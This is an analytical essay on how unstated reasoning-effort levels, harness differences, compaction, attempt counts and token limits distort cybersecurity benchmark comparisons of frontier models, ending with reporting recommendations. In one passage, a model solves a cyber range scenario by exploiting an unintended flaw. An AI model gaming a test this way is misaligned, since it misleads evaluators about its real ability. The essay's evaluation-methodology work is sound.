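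Scores depend on effort only for some models on some tests. GPT-5.5 did almost equally well at its default and at high effort in the log investigations of *Beyond Success Rate*, but GPT-5's 14-point rise with effort on CyberGym was far too large to be chance. A reader who sees a single score can't tell whether a different effort setting would have changed it much.

When a report omits the effort level, it may not have been the highest, even in tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI adopted testing those skills at the highest level as a general rule in August 2026, but its earlier cards were less uniform. In November 2025, OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at Extra High on PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce AI research. A month later it ran GPT-5.2 Thinking on the same test at high, and reported that it scored only one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Unless OpenAI reran the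 older model at high, that gap is between models run at different effort levels.

Evaluators arguably don't need equivalent effort levels, because they can compare every model at its maximum or at the default that most users get. Both comparisons are sensible, but they measure different things, so readers need to know which one the evaluator chose.

### How much of a gap belongs to the model

Write S_A(e) for model A's score at effort level e. If A ran at level e and B at level f, the gap between their published scores splits into two parts:

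S_A(e) − S_B(f) = [S_A(f) − S_B(f)] + [S_A(e) − S_A(f)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models at the same effort level. The second is what A gained or lost by running at a different level. The gap can also be split using B's change in score instead, which may give quite different results.

In detection-rule tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 57.2% at medium effort and GPT-5.1 scored 37.3% at low effort. If someone had published only those two scores, the gap would be 19.9 points. The models are 16.8 points apart when both run at low effort, so effort accounts for the other 3.1 points. They are 5.9 points apart when both run at medium, so effort accounts for 14.0. Both splits are correct because raising effort helped GPT-5.1 much more than GPT-5. The share of a gap due to the model therefore depends on the effort level chosen for the comparison, and models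 from different companies have no shared level.

### Why the same test gives another score

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking show how much a model's score can change when a test is repeated. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the model succeeded on 73% of Irregular's evasion challenges. Irregular later reran the model as a comparison for GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI reported 53%. Its score fell only from 83% to 80% on vulnerability research and stayed at 100% on network attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored 53% on evasion, which matches the older model's rerun but is 20 points below its December score.

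The later test used a subset of Irregular's challenges, which may explain the drop. The December account gives the turn limit, 1,000, but no effort level, so a difference in effort could also explain it.

Academic teams also have trouble reproducing scores. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to check earlier reports that agents solve hacking challenges at close to human level. They could not repeat the original tests because the original teams had not released enough material. On 30 web challenges, their own agents and Anthropic's Claude Code each solved 19, well short of the earlier claims. Their description of the set-up doesn't state GPT-5's effort level, so other teams can't be sure which level to use to reproduce the results. If they set none, GPT-5 ran at its default, medium.

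There are several documented ways for a repeated test to go wrong.

Default effort levels change between models, so a script that sets no level can run at a different one when someone switches it to a newer model, such as from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. There seems to be no published case of a company changing the default of an existing model, so rerunning the old model should use the same default as before.

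Current Claude models don't accept the kind of thinking budget that Wang and colleagues set on CyberGym. Another team can repeat the test only while Anthropic still serves the older models, and can't run it on the newer ones.

The harness can change the effort level sent to a model or how the model runs. Inspect lowers some effort levels before sending them. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex at xhigh in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, with web search on, and told it to resume whenever it stopped without a solution. According to OpenAI, the comparison runs used Irregular's own harness. Telling a model to resume has some of the same effect as raising its effort level, since both keep it working. GPT-5.2 Thinking still beat the newer model on network attacks, by 100% to 86%, and on vulnerability research, by 80% to 72%. Because the harnesses differed, it is hard to say whether GPT-5.3-Codex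 was worse.

**The same model name can refer to different versions.** OpenAI retrained o1 within two weeks of its release in December 2024. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the launch scores. Safeguards can also change which model responds. OpenAI routes some high-risk hacking traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model. An outside team running a hacking benchmark could easily produce such traffic, so its score might come from two models.

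The evaluator's account also matters. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score jumped after the account passed a verification check, but that the log headers don't record the account's status. Someone with only the log files could not identify the most likely cause of the jump.

Most evaluators can't confirm how a commercial model used its effort setting, because the company hides the reasoning. They can count reasoning tokens as a useful check, although Google's counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash proved unreliable in one study. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, limited access to the reasoning itself, which ordinary users don't get.

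A model's score can change between reports because the test has changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 81.8% of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex and 60% in the next card. It passed nine scenarios both times, but OpenAI had added four that it failed. OpenAI had also repaired a scenario called Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex had solved through an unintended flaw. The later table still lists GPT-5.2-Codex as passing that scenario, while GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version.

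More attempts can also turn a failure into a pass. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI model, failed all 16 attempts at one range scenario when it launched. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave it 30 attempts, and it succeeded once. A model that succeeds one time in 30 has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so an unchanged model could have produced both results.

### When the order reverses

Two models can swap places in a ranking when each runs at its own default effort level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model scores three points more than the old one at every effort level, and that going from medium to high effort raises both models' scores by five points. If the old model defaults to high and the new one to medium, the new model scores two points less. The ranking reverses whenever the better model has the lower default and the gain from the extra effort is larger than the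 gap between the models at equal effort.

In the detection-rule tests, the ranking of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 depended on which model ran at higher effort. GPT-5.2 at medium (57.2%) beat GPT-5 at low (54.1%), but GPT-5 at medium (57.2%) beat GPT-5.2 at low (49.0%). The two tied at medium. The standard errors were about three points, so GPT-5.2's win is weak, but a leaderboard would still rank it higher on those scores.

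*Beyond Success Rate* checked whether default effort settings affected its ranking on the defensive test. Claude Opus 4.8 defaults to high effort, so the team also ran GPT-5.5 at high. Opus led by 12.9 points when each model ran at its default and by 12.5 points when both ran at high. Readers can tell that the ranking held only because the team published both runs.

Settings other than reasoning effort can also change how models rank. On Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored level with Opus 4.8 when DeepSeek's spending cap was below Opus's $2.10 per attempt. When both had the same cap, DeepSeek led by ten points.

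The tie at 19 challenges in Bouchari and colleagues' tests obscures a similar difference. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had one attempt at each challenge, while the GPT-5 agents had three, and a single success counted as a solve. The simplest GPT-5 agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, an average of 15 challenges per round, and the most elaborate succeeded in 53, an average of nearly 18. Opus was therefore ahead on a single attempt. That gap might be due to the effort levels used, and running GPT-5 at a higher level might have closed it.

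Ranking successive versions of a model carries the same risk. Benkraouda and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about six points lower than GPT-5 on reverse engineering and concluded that newer models are not reliably stronger. That may be right, but they don't state the effort level for either model in that comparison, and OpenAI has changed defaults since GPT-5.

### From 27% to 76% in three months

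The most quoted trend in this field comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The post does not give the settings used. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* called the rise "a surge in model performance". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) included OpenAI's remark that models can now work on their own for longer, which is closer to what the two system cards support.

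| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF score | 27% | 76% |
| Attempts and scoring | 16 per challenge, pass@12 | 16 per challenge, pass@12 |
| Effort on the CTFs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effort on PaperBench, in the same card | High | Extra High |
| Harness | Linux machine with hacking tools | Linux machine with hacking tools |
| Context | Not stated | Up to 10 context windows, with compaction |
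| Verbosity | Highest the model was trained for | Not stated |

The challenges were probably the same in August and November. OpenAI rebuilt the set in July 2025, before GPT-5, and lists later changes to its other hacking tests but none to this one. Scores from before the rebuild aren't comparable with later ones. o3 scored 59% on the old professional set in April, while GPT-5 scored 27% on the new set, where OpenAI describes it as comparable to o3. Plotting the April, August and November scores together would show a sharp drop and a recovery, but the drop came from harder challenges.

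The cards show that compaction mattered. OpenAI calls GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's better handling of long tasks "one of the primary causes" of its improvement in hacking, where tasks produce long logs that fill the context window. Irregular, which had little time to use compaction, found the model no better than GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, the web-application test, it beat GPT-5.1 Thinking by 19 points, and OpenAI points to its ability to work across several context windows. Outside hacking, OpenAI reports that METR found no significant gain from compaction and Apollo Research found a slight, uneven one.

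Compaction is partly a property of the model and partly a setting. The harness has to support it, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the first model OpenAI trained to use it. GPT-5 with ten context windows would probably have scored more than 27%, though it might have used them badly.

Part of the rise does seem to come from the models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes a sharp jump on this test starting with GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5 that came before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5-Codex also passed two cyber range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI had not yet trained a model for compaction, so the jump must have another cause, such as the training for coding work or a change in settings that OpenAI did not report.

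We can only guess the effort levels. If OpenAI used the same levels as on PaperBench, GPT-5 ran at high and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran one level higher. In the effort comparisons on security tests, the largest gain from the lowest level to the highest was 17 points, so a single step looks too small to explain the 49-point difference between the models.

The scoring method weakens that reassurance, because most of those comparisons gave the model one attempt per task. Under pass@12, a small change per attempt can become a large change in score. If every challenge were equally hard, and attempts were independent, a score of 27% would mean that each attempt succeeded 2.6% of the time:

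1 − (1 − 0.026)^12 ≈ 0.27

If all challenges were equally hard, a score of 76% would mean an 11.2% success rate per attempt, and a gain of less than nine points in that rate would produce the full 49-point increase in the score. If a model instead always solved some challenges and never solved the rest, the gain per attempt would be the full 49 points. Real challenges lie somewhere between these extremes, and OpenAI has not published pass@1 for this test.

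The model's share of the 49-point gain can't be calculated from the two cards. The gain is the difference between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction and GPT-5 with an unknown amount of context, both at unknown effort levels. The most likely explanation is that better training and longer runs together produced most of the gain, and effort a smaller part. Testing this would require running GPT-5 with ten context windows and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with one, both at the same effort.

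Forecasters should be especially careful about extrapolating from the two scores. OpenAI expected its models to "continue on this trajectory", and a straight line through the scores passes 100% in early January 2026. GPT-5.2-Codex brought another jump in December, which OpenAI again attributes partly to compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex then only matched its CTF score, but the pass rate on the cyber ranges rose from 53% to 80%, so the flat CTF score probably reflects the test more than the model.

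### Objections

Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than anything else they varied, including effort. Their data support this for models whose scores are far apart. Claude Opus 4.7 at its worst effort level solved 44.8% of the reverse-engineering challenges, and GPT-5.3 Codex at its best solved 34.5%, so no choice of levels would put Codex ahead. Opus at its worst also beat GPT-5 at its best, but only by 1.2 percentage points, less than one challenge.

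The conclusion is weaker for models with similar scores. The nine models in the main comparison range from 44.7% to 62.4%, and neighbours are at most 4.3 points apart. Changing effort moved scores by 7 to 10 points on the harder challenges, which is about 5 to 7 points on the whole set if scores on the easy challenges didn't change. That is enough to swap neighbours almost anywhere in the list. On CyberGym, effort alone moved GPT-5 from below GPT-4.1 to first place.

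On small benchmarks, these gaps are often within chance, whatever the effort level. In Bouchari and colleagues' tests, the simplest GPT-5 agent solved 19 challenges in at least one of three runs but only 12 in all three, with every setting fixed, so a gap of a few challenges between two such agents means little.

Adding tasks and attempts reduces the error from chance but not the score difference caused by unequal effort. For two models scoring near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between them falls from 22 points on Cybench's 40 challenges to under 4 points on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. An unstated effort setting therefore matters most on large benchmarks, where readers have the best reason to trust a gap.

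Unstated effort doesn't matter when comparing the strongest models' scores on Cybench, because they have saturated the benchmark. It still matters for cheaper models and harder tests. Even among models with perfect scores, one that reaches 100% at low effort may be much cheaper to run than one that needs max effort.

### When an unstated setting does little harm

A success shows that the model can do the task at some setting, even if the effort level is unstated. For example, AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, and the effort level would only be needed to estimate the cost of an attack.

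Very large score gaps are also safe to treat as differences between models. None of the effort tests changed a score by nearly as much as Cybench's best score has risen since 2024. Comparisons within one document can be reliable too, if the evaluator used the same configuration throughout and says so, as Anthropic did when it compared Mythos Preview with older Claude models. The absolute scores may be too low, but the ranking is more trustworthy.

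An unstated effort setting does the most harm when someone uses a score to show that a model can't do something. In November 2025, OpenAI's advisers decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the company's High threshold for hacking, and the evidence included CTF and cyber range results reported without an effort level. Irregular judged that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, after tests that made little use of compaction. Both judgments may have been correct, but a failure at medium effort is much weaker evidence of inability than a failure at Extra High, and readers of the system card can't tell which effort level the tests used.

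## Ways to set and report effort in an evaluation

Anyone who runs a hacking benchmark chooses an effort level for each model, even if only by keeping the default. The right choice depends on what the score is for. Testing whether a model is dangerous requires the highest score it can reach. A buyer wants the most solved tasks per dollar, and a researcher tracking progress needs the same rule for every model.

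### Six designs

| Design | Question it answers | Cost for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Every model at its default | What does a user get without changing anything? | One run of the benchmark |
| The same label for all | How do models compare at levels with the same name? | One run |
| Matched reasoning tokens or matched cost | Which model does more with the same resources? | One run with a cap, or one run at each of several levels |
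| Every model at maximum | What does each model do when cost doesn't matter? | One run at the most expensive level |
| Best score over all levels | What is the highest score at any setting? | One run at every level |
| Full effort curve | How does the score change with effort? | One run at every level |

Running every model at its default effort level costs little and matches how most people use the models. It suits a company whose staff will never change the setting. But developers choose different defaults, so the comparison partly measures those choices. It is also a poor way to test how dangerous a model is, because an attacker can raise the effort level.

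Using the same effort label for different models can make a comparison unfair, because "high" is the top level on some models and the middle one on others. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's models at xhigh and OpenAI's at high, and called both "high reasoning effort", evidently because they judged that different labels gave a better match. The same label works best for testing one model with two prompts or harnesses, since it then means the same thing in both runs.

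An evaluator can give models the same cap on reasoning tokens, but newer models often don't support one and older models may not use all of it. It is more reliable to run each model at several effort levels and compare scores where the models used similar numbers of tokens. Even then, one model's tokens may cost several times as much as another's.

Matching cost avoids this problem because money is a common unit. *Beyond Success Rate* could calculate Cybench scores at lower caps from its logs because the agents did not know about the cap, so a lower one would not have changed their behaviour before it stopped them. Buyers also need figures such as the cost per solved challenge, which was $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8.

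Cost per solve can mislead on its own, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, at $0.42, because it refused most of its attempts and spent almost nothing on them. An API bill also leaves out the time people spend waiting. Sun and colleagues priced that time at the average American wage, $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. Waiting would matter much less for an agent that searches for vulnerabilities overnight.

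A full effort curve lets readers pick the point that answers their question, as OpenAI noted when it published curves for GPT-5.6, but it is expensive to produce. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each, so five attempts at each of its 71 CTF challenges would cost about $3,550 at one effort level and $17,750 at five levels. On a small benchmark, many of the bends in the curve will be noise. If two models' curves cross, their ranking depends on the effort level.

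Evaluators can do one set of runs at each effort level with a generous limit and calculate the scores at lower limits from the logs, so they don't need separate runs for each limit.

### Why maximum effort can miss the highest score

The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, took the maximum-effort approach when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. The results table gives each model's reasoning level beside its name, with xhigh for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and max for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can therefore see which settings CAISI used for its estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

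The same settings are less suitable for CAISI's cost comparison, which found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. If GPT-5.4 mini also ran at xhigh for that comparison, a buyer might get nearly the same results for less money at medium. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

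Testing a model only at maximum effort can miss its best score. Claude Opus 4.7's reverse engineering scores fell as effort rose, so a test at the highest level alone would have given its worst result.

Taking the best score over all levels avoids this mistake but introduces another. Suppose that effort makes no difference to a model, and an evaluator runs it at six levels. The six scores will still differ by chance, and the best of them will usually be higher than the model's true rate. The expected excess is roughly

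c × √(r / 2n)

where n is the number of tasks and r is the share of tasks whose outcome changes between two identical runs. The factor c grows with the number of levels, from 0.85 for three to 1.27 for six. In Kouremetis and colleagues' Cybench runs, r was about 0.19. At that rate, the best score would be too high by this many percentage points:

| Tasks, with one attempt each | Best of three levels | Best of six levels |
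|---|---|---|
| 40 (Cybench) | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| 300 (CyberGym subset) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,507 (full CyberGym) | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Reporting each model's best score across effort levels also favors models with more levels, because they have more chances to score high by luck. GPT-5.6 has six levels and Gemini 3.1 Pro has three, so if the two were equally good on Cybench and effort didn't matter, GPT-5.6 would score about two points higher on average.

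The usual way to keep the choice of effort level from inflating the score is to choose the level on one set of tasks and report the score on another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of ten members that includes the American and British governments, suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On Cybench, that would leave 8 to 12 challenges for the final score, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. According to the document, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more.

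On a benchmark of only 40 challenges, it would be better to find the best effort level, rerun every task at that level and report only the second result. This takes one more pass through the benchmark and removes the effect of luck in the first run, but the chosen level may still happen to suit these particular challenges.

### Starting low and escalating

An evaluator or user doesn't have to choose one level for every task. Sun and colleagues tested a policy they call naïve laddering, in which a model tries each task at its lowest reasoning level and tries again at its highest only if an outside check finds that the first attempt failed. The cost includes both attempts. These are three of their results on Terminal-Bench:

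| Model | Solved at highest effort | Solved with escalation | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

All eight models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with escalation than at their highest effort level. Escalation cost less for four of the models and more for the other four. On the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software repair benchmark, escalation was cheaper for seven of the eight models, with a median saving of 15.5%.

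Sun and colleagues emphasise that escalation matched or beat the highest effort level for every model on every benchmark. Escalation has an advantage in this comparison because it keeps every task the model solved at low effort and gives it a second attempt, at high effort, on the rest. The fixed-effort runs allowed only one attempt. If the researchers combined their existing runs, as seems likely, escalation could not have solved fewer tasks than the high-effort run alone. A fairer test of its success rate would give both policies two attempts.

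The savings are more informative. If a low-effort attempt costs L on average and succeeds with probability p, and a high-effort attempt costs H, the average cost of escalation is

L + (1 − p) × H

Trying low effort first and escalating only the failures saves money when L / H, the cost of a low-effort attempt relative to a high-effort one, is less than p, the low-effort success rate. In a hypothetical case where a low-effort attempt costs 40% as much as a high-effort one and succeeds 75% of the time, escalation costs 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 times as much as using high effort from the start. If the low-effort attempt succeeds only 25% of the time, escalation costs 1.15 times as much. The real savings are probably smaller than the formula suggests, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the hard ones, on which high effort costs the most.

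The policy depends on a reliable check, and Sun and colleagues note that many real uses lack one. They also let models choose their own effort level after reading the task description, without a check, and this was not consistently better than choosing at random.

Comparing a submitted string with the flag is an almost perfect check on a CTF solution and takes negligible compute. Many real attacks are also easy to check, since an intruder can tell whether a stolen password works or a command has run on the target machine. An attacker could therefore try many targets at low effort and use high effort only where the first attempt failed.

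A danger test should measure the share of challenges that a model solves at any effort level, together with the total cost of the attempts, because an attacker keeps every success, whichever level produced it. This share isn't inflated in the way that the best single-level score is, provided the evaluator reports it as the result of several attempts. It could be higher than the score at every individual level if the model solves different challenges at different levels.

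CTFs make escalation look easier than it would be against a defended target. The evaluator resets the machine after a failed attempt, while a real failure might trigger an alarm, lock an account or crash the service, so the attacker might not get a second try.

### AISI's curves over compute

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* argued that a curve of success against test-time compute describes a model's ability better than a single score. It measured test-time compute as the total number of tokens an agent may use on a task. AISI had already found that hacking scores rise with this limit. The new analysis covered seven benchmarks, including 71 CTF challenges and The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

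AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, based on 78 of its own CTF tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and human time is only a rough measure of difficulty.

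The token limit also affects estimates of progress. AISI measures each model by its 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. It previously estimated that the time horizons of the best models on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate used a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI acknowledged understated what the models could do.

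For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For the current best models, the larger limit raises the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A fixed rule is still right for studying progress, because without one a change in the test could look like a change in the models. But results at a single low limit leave out much of what newer models have gained. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper gives the details behind AISI's post, recommend comparing model generations at the same token limits, over a wide range of limits.

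On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving with extra compute within the limit that evaluators usually set. AISI thinks the gains from extra compute are largest where agents can check their own work, as they can in hacking. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even as average scores rose.

AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token limit until a model stops solving harder tasks. Evaluators could do the same for effort by testing higher levels until the score stops rising. AISI's curves don't measure the effect of effort, because each model in the main experiment kept one effort setting. Effort and the token limit need to be tested together, because the best effort level can depend on the limit.

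### What official guidance asks for

NAAIMES gives the clearest official advice on effort. It tells evaluators to choose a reasoning effort that fits the purpose of the test and to report it with the results. It also tells them to record the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. Evaluators who try several settings should record which ones they rejected and why.

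The document formally covers only simpler automated tests, not agentic evaluations such as CTF challenges in which a model runs commands, although it says that many of its practices apply to those too. For agentic evaluations, it refers evaluators to other guidance, including a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. All of this advice is voluntary, but NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible, which would be hard to achieve without recording the effort level.

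CAISI, which is part of NIST, released the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, as CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. The draft covers both language models and agents, and its practices are voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's test-design principles as comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control and performance optimization. These can conflict, because performance optimization favours finding the best setting for each model, while comparability favours keeping the settings the same.

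The draft apparently discusses effort as well. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, links the draft's advice on cost control to higher reasoning effort, which can raise scores. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, wanted the draft to go further on repeated runs. They argue that evaluators should treat repetition as a requirement.

### What a report should state

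McFadyen and colleagues describe their test set-up more fully than most. They report the effort level for each company's models, the reasoning budget (16,000 tokens per request), the total token limit, the compaction threshold (130,000 tokens) and the number of attempts (five). They also report whether the harness flagged wrong answers to the model.

Even so, it is hard to tell what effort setting or thinking budget some models received. The team ran its tests in Inspect, which changes xhigh to high for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 16,000-token budget probably applied only to Claude. A report should therefore give both the setting the evaluator requested and the one the model received.

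Here is a complete entry for an invented model on an invented set of 40 CTF challenges:

| What to state | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Model X, version of 14 October 2026, through the developer's own API |
| Effort requested and applied | Requested xhigh; the harness sent high, because the model has no xhigh level |
| Thinking budget | None; the model does not accept one |
| Realized reasoning tokens | Median of 41,000 per attempt, from the API's own count |
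| Run limits | 10 million tokens and 300 turns; 9 attempts reached the token limit and none reached the turn limit |
| Compaction | Summary of earlier turns when the context was 90% full; used in 31 attempts |
| Attempts | 5 per challenge, 200 in total, with up to 3 guesses at the flag in each |
| Harness version | Version 2.3 of a public harness, with the exact code version and prompt published |
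| Refusals | 6 attempts, counted as failures |
| Date | 12–14 November 2026 |
| Score | 122 of 200 attempts solved (61.0%) |

With this entry, another team could repeat the test at high effort. Readers could also work out that the score would have been 4.5 points higher if all nine attempts that ran out of tokens had succeeded, and up to another 3 points higher without the six refusals. The entry can't show what Model X would have scored at low or medium effort, so an evaluator who tested those levels should publish a row for each.
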